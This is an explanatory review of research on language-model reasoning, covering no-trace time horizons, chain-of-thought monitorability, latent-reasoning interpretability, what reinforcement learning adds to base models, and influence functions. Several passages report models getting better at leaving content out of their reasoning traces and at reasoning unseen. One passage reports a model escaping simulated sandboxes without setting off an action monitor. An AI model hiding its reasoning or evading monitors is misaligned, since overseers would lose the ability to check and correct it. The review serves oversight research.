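Researchers often express a model's ability to answer without a trace as a time horizon, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Estimate how long a person would need for each problem.
2. Make the model answer immediately, and record whether it is right.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve passes 50%.

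With h as the horizon and s as the steepness of the curve, the success rate on a problem that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

The human times are often estimates. For *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.5 how long the median AIME participant would take to solve each problem in a set of easy mathematics problems. Greenblatt thought the answers were roughly reasonable, but any systematic error in them would change the measured time horizon.

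The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests new models in a similar way. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out any working that were estimated to take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. The increase fits the improvement in unwritten reasoning that Lindsey reported for Claude Mythos 5.2.

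*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier UK AISI estimate of 30 minutes and reports a separate attempt to measure the horizon. The researchers ran Astra on 31 sets of short-answer tests and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. The fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but this was unreliable because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets, containing tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. They think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and give a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The result is compatible with UK AISI's figure but adds only weak support, since it depends so heavily on the imaginary sets.

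A long horizon also doesn't mean that the model reliably solves everything shorter. On the curve with the 18.7-minute horizon, s is about 0.55, so Astra's success rate falls to 80% on tasks that take a person a minute and a half and is still about 34% on tasks that take an hour.

The horizon also varies widely by subject. Across the sixteen test sets that gave usable horizons of their own, including a few with longer answers, it ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a type of arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours on a test of judging an AI agent's behaviour from its actions. The median was two or three minutes. We therefore can't infer from a horizon of 40 minutes on competition mathematics how long a plan a model could form without writing. One reader of the Astra results argued that even four minutes of planning would be enough for a person to consider whether to escape and how. But the tests measure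 answers to questions that somebody else has set out clearly, and a model that recognises the solution may need very little time for a problem that takes a person a long time.

Another test is easier to relate to the limit on layers because it requires a series of lookups, each of which depends on the last. Astra answered perfectly with up to ten lookups, which is direct evidence that it can carry out a fairly long chain of dependent steps without writing any of them down.

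Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt as filler also raised Astra's score on competition mathematics, from 77.1% to 89.5%, so its immediate answers understate what it can do without written reasoning. On a test of strategic choices with numerical answers, however, 100 counting tokens lowered its score by about 10 points.

### Whether traces are becoming less informative

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why traces are useful to an observer. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to keep information out of a trace even when told to. Results from 2026 suggest that both claims are becoming less true.

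In March, the evidence on the second point was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reports tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a normal problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a keyword. The share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were failing to comply and then continued to fail. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined as traces grew longer. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

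OpenAI acknowledged that following a user's instruction is only a proxy for hiding something, and that it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. Lack of practice seems to be part of the reason. In April, METR (2026) reported that fine-tuning (a short period of further training) raised models' scores on the same tests by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The gain was 5.0 points without the one type of instruction that closely resembled the training examples.

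By December, UK AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces, 凤凰网科技 reports. The recent models still struggled to do this throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. The tests gave the models explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit content in normal use.

OpenAI's later research looks at the causes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured both the ability to reason without a trace and control over the trace. They found that unwritten reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

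perplexity = exp( −average of ln p(token) )

Here p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control over the trace.

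The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the result for OLMo. Both could be right, because the earlier result came from one small model trained only on mathematics, and other kinds of reinforcement learning may reward following instructions more. The effect of perplexity is harder to avoid, because developers lower perplexity to make models more capable in general. Ordinary progress in pretraining should therefore also increase the amount of reasoning that models can leave unwritten. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, but they conclude that larger and more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

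Direct tests of monitorability show the same trend. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) found that longer traces made models easier to monitor, and that monitors that saw only actions and outputs did far worse than those that read the trace. The GPT-6 Astra model card, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI write that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

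Observers who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can still watch its actions, but that is becoming less reliable too. UK AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

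### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models don't have to turn their intermediate results into words. After each pass, they feed a vector back into the bottom layer as the next input instead of choosing a token. This method, called latent reasoning, allows as many dependent steps as writing does without limiting each result to the 17 or so bits of a token, but it leaves no text to read.

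In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model of this kind, based on Llama 3.2 1B. The model was trained to solve problems both in words and through six latent vectors, and to have similar activations at the point of answering in both cases.

The researchers first checked whether the vectors helped. They trained a single model to answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in vectors, so that all three methods benefited from the same training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 36.7% right when answering immediately, 41.6% with vectors and 42.1% with words. On questions about common sense, the vectors made no difference.

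They then used problems such as one in which a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and each current member then recruits 2 more people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. Using the logit lens, they usually found the first intermediate result in the third vector and the second in the fifth, even when the model's final answer was wrong.

Patching showed that the model used these values. Accuracy stayed the same when the researchers replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate result, but fell noticeably when those problems had a different one. When they replaced the fifth vector to change the second result, the model gave the matching new answer in a minority of cases, but much more often than with a random vector.

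The latent vectors don't fully explain the model's answers, however. The researchers also obscured the numbers in the prompt by averaging its activations over many versions of the problem, which made the model fail almost every time. Restoring the latent vectors brought accuracy back to only about 20%, compared with 55% when the prompt was intact. Although 8 and 16 are enough to calculate 24 in the example, the model must normally get some of what it needs from the prompt.

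The method may not work as well on a more capable latent reasoning model. Cywinski and colleagues point out that their model learned to reason in words at the same time, which may have made its vectors resemble written steps. The written solutions in its training left out the final step, and the final answer didn't appear in the latent vectors either, which supports this explanation. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no written solutions to imitate, might use vectors that the logit lens can't read.

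The problems also came from templates with exactly two intermediate results, so the researchers knew what to look for. Brauer and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging for larger models, because the same lens worked on models hundreds of times larger that had no special training to use filler. But those tasks also had simple intermediate values. Neither study shows that researchers could read an unwritten argument about, for example, whether to trust an email.

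### Turning activations into text

Reading unwritten reasoning on unfamiliar problems requires a method that doesn't need to be told the intermediate results in advance. Brauer and colleagues built one for filler tokens:

1. Apply the logit lens to every layer at every filler token.
2. Subtract the average scores across many questions, which removes tokens that appear whatever the question is.
3. Add up the remaining scores across positions and list the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
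4. Ask a language model to work out the intermediate values from the list.

With the best language model as judge, this method recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values, depending on the task and the model. The right value was already among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases, so the judge helped a good deal.

A fluent judge could guess a plausible value, so the researchers removed the true values from the list to see whether the judge could still find them. This test and a similar one indicated that the judge was choosing from values that were actually in the list. The researchers also repeated the reading with a different lens, and the accuracies were within two percentage points of the original at the same layers and positions.

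Neither check shows that the model used the decoded values, so the researchers went back to copying information between questions. On sums of two facts, they copied information only from the dots where one of the facts was readable. This had most of the effect of copying from all the dots, and copying from the other dots did almost nothing. That is good evidence that the decoded text described something the model was using. This check would be harder on an open-ended task, because the researcher would need a second problem that differed only in the decoded thought, and would have to predict how the answer should change.

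## What training adds to the base model

Training a base model to reason might create a new ability, or it might only elicit one, meaning the model learns to use an ability it already had. This affects whether researchers should look for a skill's origin in pretraining or in the later training.

### When a base model already has an ability

People who say that a base model "already has" an ability may mean that it passes any of these tests:

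- It succeeds if it gets enough attempts.
- It succeeds when researchers add a steering vector to its activations.
- It succeeds after a small amount of further training.

All of these tests are too easy to pass if researchers set no limits. A program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof, and enough training can teach a network things it has never seen. A claim about elicitation therefore means little unless researchers also report the number of attempts, the kind of vector or the amount of training.

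Tests of whether the original model already had an ability can also disagree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With random sampling, the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so by this test it already had the ability. Adding a direction associated with the training to the original model's activations recovered only a small part of the improvement, so by this second test it mostly lacked the ability.

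Elicitation can still make a large practical difference. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who asks only once, but it becomes much more useful if training raises its success rate to 60%.

### Success over many attempts

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then the chance of solving it within k attempts is

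1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being solved within 256 attempts.

RL-trained models solved more problems than their starting models on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share that the model solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already find, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. In contrast, a model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model regardless of the number of attempts, which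 suggests that it learned something new from R1.

With so many attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the problems it solved least often. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that luck explains most of the result. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

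Yue and colleagues also claim that the RL-trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, but their evidence is much weaker. They sampled solutions to two AIME problems and found that the RL-trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even if a few tokens are very unlikely. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead had a probability of 0.01 each, the perplexity would rise only to 1.16, although the base model would choose all ten only once in 10^20 attempts.

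### Steering a base model to reason

Another way to test for elicitation is to make a base model reason without changing its weights. The project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, in which a reasoning model told a base model when to backtrack, grew into a larger study of many reasoning behaviours. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid of the two models and revised the work substantially for a 2026 conference. The revised method has four steps:

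1. They collected sentences from a reasoning model's traces, averaged the activations over each sentence, and used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into categories. There were 10 categories for the smallest model and 15 for a 7B one. A language model then gave them names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declarations".
2. They had the base model read the reasoning model's traces, and found the positions where its most probable next token differed from what the reasoning model had written. The autoencoder assigned each position to a category.
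3. They trained one steering vector per category to make the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens at those positions. A small extra network learned how strongly to apply the vector.
4. They gave the base model new questions. As it wrote, the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the program added that category's vector to the base model's activations.

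The base model still produced every token. The researchers measured how much of the gap in accuracy between the two models the hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four RL-trained models and about 8% for four distilled models. The average for distilled models rises to 11% if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The comparison is clearest for three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

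| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, whereas distillation also changes the skills themselves. Yue and colleagues similarly found that only distillation let a model solve more problems. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors. Almost all of the steering for R1-Distill-14B came from two categories, restating the problem and remarks such as "Hmm", so the method may have missed most of what that model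 does.

The base model's low starting score also inflates the apparent effect. The researchers gave it only the question and a place for the answer, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, whereas they told the reasoning models to reason step by step. In the revised paper, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 69% on GSM8K, and the hybrid with ORZ-32B scored 95.5%. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported 92.6% for the same base model on the same test. A better prompt might therefore produce much of the hybrid's improvement. That would still be elicitation, but it wouldn't require a guide for when to use each skill.

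The first version also reached a different conclusion about distillation. It tested four distilled models and QwQ-32B, reported that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap, and argued that reinforcement learning therefore teaches timing. But most of its evidence came from the distilled models, which had learned by imitation. With the revised method, those models were the ones that didn't fit the theory. For the Llama pair, recovery on GSM8K fell from 56.1% to slightly below zero. Some of the early percentages were also sensitive to small changes in score because the gaps were tiny. In one pair, recovering 81.8% of the gap meant gaining 1.8 percentage points out of 2.2.

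### How much the guide contributes

The hybrid's success doesn't show that the base model could have solved the problems alone, because the reasoning model that guided it may have had the right answers. Suppose the base model is about to write that 17 × 24 is 398, and the reasoning model would write 408. Their disagreement triggers the steering. The vector for calculations contains nothing specific to 408, but applying it at that moment pushes the base model away from a mistake. The reasoning model could therefore be detecting errors as well as choosing when to use a skill.

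Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two RL-trained models. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for these models on two tests. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models. Choosing the category at random reduced recovery to 20–28%. Steering at random positions reduced it to 28% for the 32B model and below zero for the 1.5B model. These controls show that the vectors, the categories and the timing all matter. They don't isolate the effect of the guide's knowledge of the problem, because they removed good timing and error detection together.

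Applying a few vectors to 5% to 12% of tokens could convey enough information to specify a correct answer, although the researchers argue that it can't. Each choice among 15 categories can convey up to 3.9 bits, so 30 steered tokens in a 500-token solution could convey about 117 bits. Specifying one of 1,000 possible AIME answers takes only about 10 bits. The guide probably doesn't transmit answers this way, because the vectors are the same for every problem.

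A better control would use a guide that has no access to the answer, such as a classifier that reads only the base model's activations. Researchers could also check whether the hybrid solves problems that its guide gets wrong. The hybrid with the smallest RL-trained model scored 39.2% on one test, slightly above the model's own 38.5%, but these scores don't show whether the two solved the same problems.

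A larger model can add ability that a base model lacks, even when it writes only a small share of the tokens. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had an 8B reasoning model write about 13% of the tokens in a 0.6B base model's solutions, at positions where the two models strongly disagreed. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, while a 0.6B reasoning model averaged 43.4%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 3.3% of problems within eight attempts, and the pair solved 70.0%. The 8B model's tokens were often about planning, and letting it write 4% of tokens at well-chosen positions helped more than letting it write 25% at random ones. Shen and colleagues describe this as recovering the base model's reasoning, but the larger model may have supplied the plans. Because the 8B model wrote actual tokens,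 it had far more influence than it would have had by choosing among category vectors.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the possible contributions of reinforcement learning. They measured the first-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained directly from it on 120 AIME problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% |
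| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| As above, taking the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, taking the RL-trained model's top choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% |

The base model almost matched the RL-trained model's accuracy when the RL-trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. The effect of "Alright" is less certain than it looks, because the base model's score varied between about 8% and 10% across runs and beginning with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

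They also tried a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after a formula when the base model was about to start a new heading. Accuracy fell to 4.5%. This fits the idea that timing matters, because the same word helped when the RL-trained model chose where to put it. But in a sample of successful solutions, opening and pause words made up only about 2% of the meaningful replacements. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, some of which may have made no difference. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest testing the timing theory more directly by keeping only the reflective words that the RL-trained model chooses and comparing them with a rule that inserts such words equally often. They did not run this test.

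### Old representations with new effects

Training can also give an existing representation a new role, which is hard to classify as either eliciting or creating an ability. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They ran the same traces through both models and made a steering vector for each from its average activations shortly before a backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

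The base model's vector and the distilled model's vector were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack more, by about as much as adding its own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The vector didn't directly raise the probability of words such as "Wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that can lead to backtracking.

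Ward and colleagues conclude that training connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. Their results are good evidence that distillation reuses parts of the base model, even though the hybrid method recovered almost none of the gap for the same pair of models. They don't fully explain backtracking, because the direction was often active when the model didn't backtrack and sometimes inactive when it did. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though much less than the vector did.

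Ward and colleagues could not make the base model backtrack, which seems to conflict with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steered base models checked and revised their work. The difference may come from how each group made its vectors. Ward and colleagues averaged activations that the model already produced, whereas Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to make the base model imitate a reasoning model. A trained vector can reveal an effect that averaging misses, but it also adds a little training, so its success is weaker evidence that the base model had the behaviour ready to use.

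### Behaviours that must come first

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a model that never checks its work can't be rewarded for checking. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

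Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models of similar size, started with similarly low scores, but after the same training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. To test whether these behaviours explained the difference, researchers first trained Llama on solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed them, then repeated the original training. Llama improved as much as Qwen when the examples included backtracking. Examples with the same behaviours but wrong answers worked equally well, while examples filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30% to 35%.

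This is strong evidence that the behaviours caused the improvement, at least in this game, because the controls rule out longer answers and correct solutions as the explanation. The result also shows why tests for an existing ability can conflict. Llama rarely displayed these behaviours on its own, but a short period of imitation was enough for reinforcement learning to build on them. When the examples had included all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking and reduced the other two.

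### Improvement from random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH500 after reinforcement learning with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards should be useless if reinforcement learning teaches models to solve problems, because the model can't learn from them which solutions are right.

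The Qwen model's gain from training on random rewards may have little to do with reasoning. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, the model completed the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of the problems in pretraining. The benefit of random rewards largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025, and models from two other families improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the official chat format sharply lowered the Qwen model's score, so much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the score it already had without that format.

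Researchers disagree about why random rewards have any effect. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, may favour habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead links the gains to training that makes the model's choices less random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the instruction may bring out useful habits that random updates sometimes reinforce.

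These results are a reason for caution about the hybrid experiment. All four of its RL-trained pairs used Qwen2.5 base models, and two of its three tests took problems from the same collection as MATH500. If steering helped a model recall a memorized solution, that would count as recovered reasoning. Repeating the experiment with RL-trained models from other families, on problems written after those models were pretrained, would show how far the 76% figure generalizes.

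### Evidence for new abilities

The reinforcement learning recipe makes it hard for a model to learn from a problem it never solves. If all 16 outputs are wrong, they get the same accuracy reward, so none has an advantage over the others. Training on somewhat easier problems first could help the model occasionally solve a harder one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in stages can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly suggests that new behaviour is most likely near the limit of what a model can already do.

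*KARL* (2026) used three rounds of reinforcement learning to train a model to search for information over many steps. The trained model's best score from two attempts was higher than the starting model's best from 16, and training raised the score at every number of attempts tested. *KARL* presents this as learning beyond what the starting model could do, but 16 attempts are too few to establish that. In the experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the RL-trained model was still well ahead after 64 attempts, and the base model caught up only at 256. Similarly, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made simple facts easier to recall, but that the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

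Comparing models over many attempts can also underestimate what training adds. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues let the RL-trained model choose about 4% of the tokens and the base model choose the rest, the combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, while each model alone solved about 61%. The combination's lead over the RL-trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not. This suggests that the RL-trained model had learned useful choices, and that its narrower range of solutions partly hid their value. The researchers don't claim that it had learned reasoning the base model was incapable of.

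*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short training mostly elicits existing abilities, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. This seems reasonable given the evidence from small models, but it may not hold for the strongest ones. Yue, Venhoff, Zhang and their colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters on problems with known answers. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved an open research problem in one attempt. A comparable test for that model would require running its base model on the same problem many times and having experts or a proof checker judge each attempt.

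## Which training examples are responsible

Researchers may also want to know which training examples a behaviour came from, whether training created the ability or only elicited it. Suppose a model correctly finds the slope of the line through two points. It may have been trained on a page that works out the same slope, or it may have learned the method from pages about other lines. Calling a particular page responsible is a counterfactual claim that the model would have been less likely to write this answer if it had not been trained on that page.

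The most direct way to test whether a page of training data influenced a model's answer is to remove the page, train the model again from the start and compare the two models. Doing this for five million pages would take five million training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s and researchers later adapted to neural networks, estimate the result without retraining.

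### From a removed example to a formula

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the derivation. A model's parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss L(z, θ) measures how badly it predicts an example z. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over n examples. The derivation then has four steps:

1. Add a small extra weight ε to one example z, so that training minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · L(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n removes the example.
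2. Use the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, so (1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. Work out how the minimum moves as ε changes. Differentiating the equation in step 2 at ε = 0 gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where the matrix H, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average loss.
4. Multiply this movement by the gradient of the loss on q, the output to be explained, and by −1/n.

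This gives

change in L(q) after removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

A positive value means that removing z would make the model worse at predicting q, so z supported that output. Comparing the two gradients shows whether learning z and learning q move the parameters in the same direction. The inverse curvature gives less weight to parameters that the rest of the data strongly constrains.

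The estimate is good only when removing the example changes the model's parameters very little. Suppose a model has one parameter, always predicts the same number, and has a loss of half the squared error. Its best prediction is then the average of its training examples. If 100 examples average 5, one of them is 9 and the query is 6, the two gradients are 5 − 6 = −1 and 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature is 1. The formula estimates that removing the 9 will raise the loss on the query by 4/100 = 0.040, close to the true increase of 0.041. If the only examples are 2, 4 and 9, which also average 5, the estimate is 1.33 but the true increase is 4.

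Curvature can change which training example matters more. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 1) for the query, (3, 0) for document A and (0, 1) for document B. Taking the dot product of each document's gradient with the query's gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, dividing each parameter's contribution by its curvature changes the scores to 0.3 for A and 1 for B.

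### What large models force researchers to approximate

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The smaller model's Hessian would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so they used EK-FAC, a method that treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from much smaller matrices. They included only the MLPs and treated attention as fixed, so the scores miss anything a document taught the model about which earlier text to use. Even so, they had to estimate about 70 billion numbers for the 7B model.

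The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers usually stop before that. The curvature may be zero or negative in some directions. If it is zero, the inverse doesn't exist, and if it is negative, the derivation doesn't justify using the inverse. Adding a small constant to the curvature makes the calculation possible, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such fixes move the estimate away from the effect of removing an example and retraining.

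Scoring every document for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues instead sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, compressed the gradients for all their questions, and went through the sample once. On a model with 124 million parameters, scores computed with their extra shortcuts had a correlation of 0.93 with scores from a fuller version of the method. This comparison doesn't test the assumptions that both versions share.

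Correctness has no gradient, because an answer is either right or wrong, so Ruis and colleagues used the log-probability of the model's whole response instead. To test whether the influence scores also predict accuracy, they fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading questions, many of which involve counting or subtraction. They then removed 2,000 examples and trained again. Accuracy was 57% after removing random examples, 43% after removing those with the most similar gradients, and 38% after removing those with the highest influence scores. This is good evidence that the scores find groups of examples that matter in fine-tuning. The benefit of estimating curvature, which influence scores do and gradient similarity does not, is less certain, because the two methods were about equal when 1,000 examples were removed. The researchers did not try the same test on pretraining data, which would be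 extremely expensive.

### Documents that show a method

Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics questions that took a few steps to solve: two-step arithmetic, slopes or simple equations. The models showed brief working before answering, but neither had the kind of training that produces long reasoning traces. To compare responses of different lengths, the researchers divided each influence score by the information in the response, measured in nats.

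Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, and the same was true of most of the other mathematical tasks. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. The researchers also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but contained their own answers, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" These mostly showed no correlation either, so similar wording can't explain the whole result.

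The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Many of the intermediate results, including steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, appeared elsewhere in the sample, in documents with lower scores. The top documents often contained a method. For all 20 slope questions, the 35B model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope, such as a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

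Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers, instead of retrieving answers. The influence of a typical document, per nat of response, was indeed lower for mathematical questions than for factual ones, and it varied less from question to question. These results don't show that influence was spread more evenly across documents, and in the 35B model the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones. The researchers say this difference could be noise, since the top document for the most extreme question was unrelated to that question.

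The random sample could also have missed any rare documents that the models relied on for mathematics. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple calculations, especially because the top documents were so relevant.

Scoring the whole response matters more for the interpretation. A response to a factual question is largely the answer itself, whereas a response to a slope question is largely phrases such as "Calculate the difference in x-coordinates". A document containing the right number could affect only a few of those tokens, so it would be unlikely to reach the top 500 even if it strongly affected the number. One response from the 7B model also includes a false step. It reaches a ratio of 1/−1, describes multiplying this by −1, and gives −1, which happens to be the right answer. A document that made this false step more likely would count as influential, just as one that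 taught subtraction would. Scoring only the tokens that state results would show whether the procedural documents affect the calculation itself or mainly how the model presents it.

### Removing a property and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the strongest test of whether influence scores find the right examples. They chose a property of the training data, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and proceeded as follows:

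1. Remove every example with the property that a filter can find.
2. Train one model on the full data and another on what remains.
3. Keep the test sentences that only the first model gets right, since it must have learned these from the removed examples.
4. Calculate influence scores for the first model and check whether the removed examples come out on top.

They scored each training example by its influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". The subtraction should cancel out everything the two sentences share.

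The removed examples had higher scores on average than the rest of the data in most settings, but they didn't always rank highest. In the largest models, 86% of the best method's ten highest-scoring examples had the property for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive words like "himself". For facts, the figure was 35% with one collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. BM25, an old search method that only matches words, found the reflexives every time but did worse than influence functions on facts.

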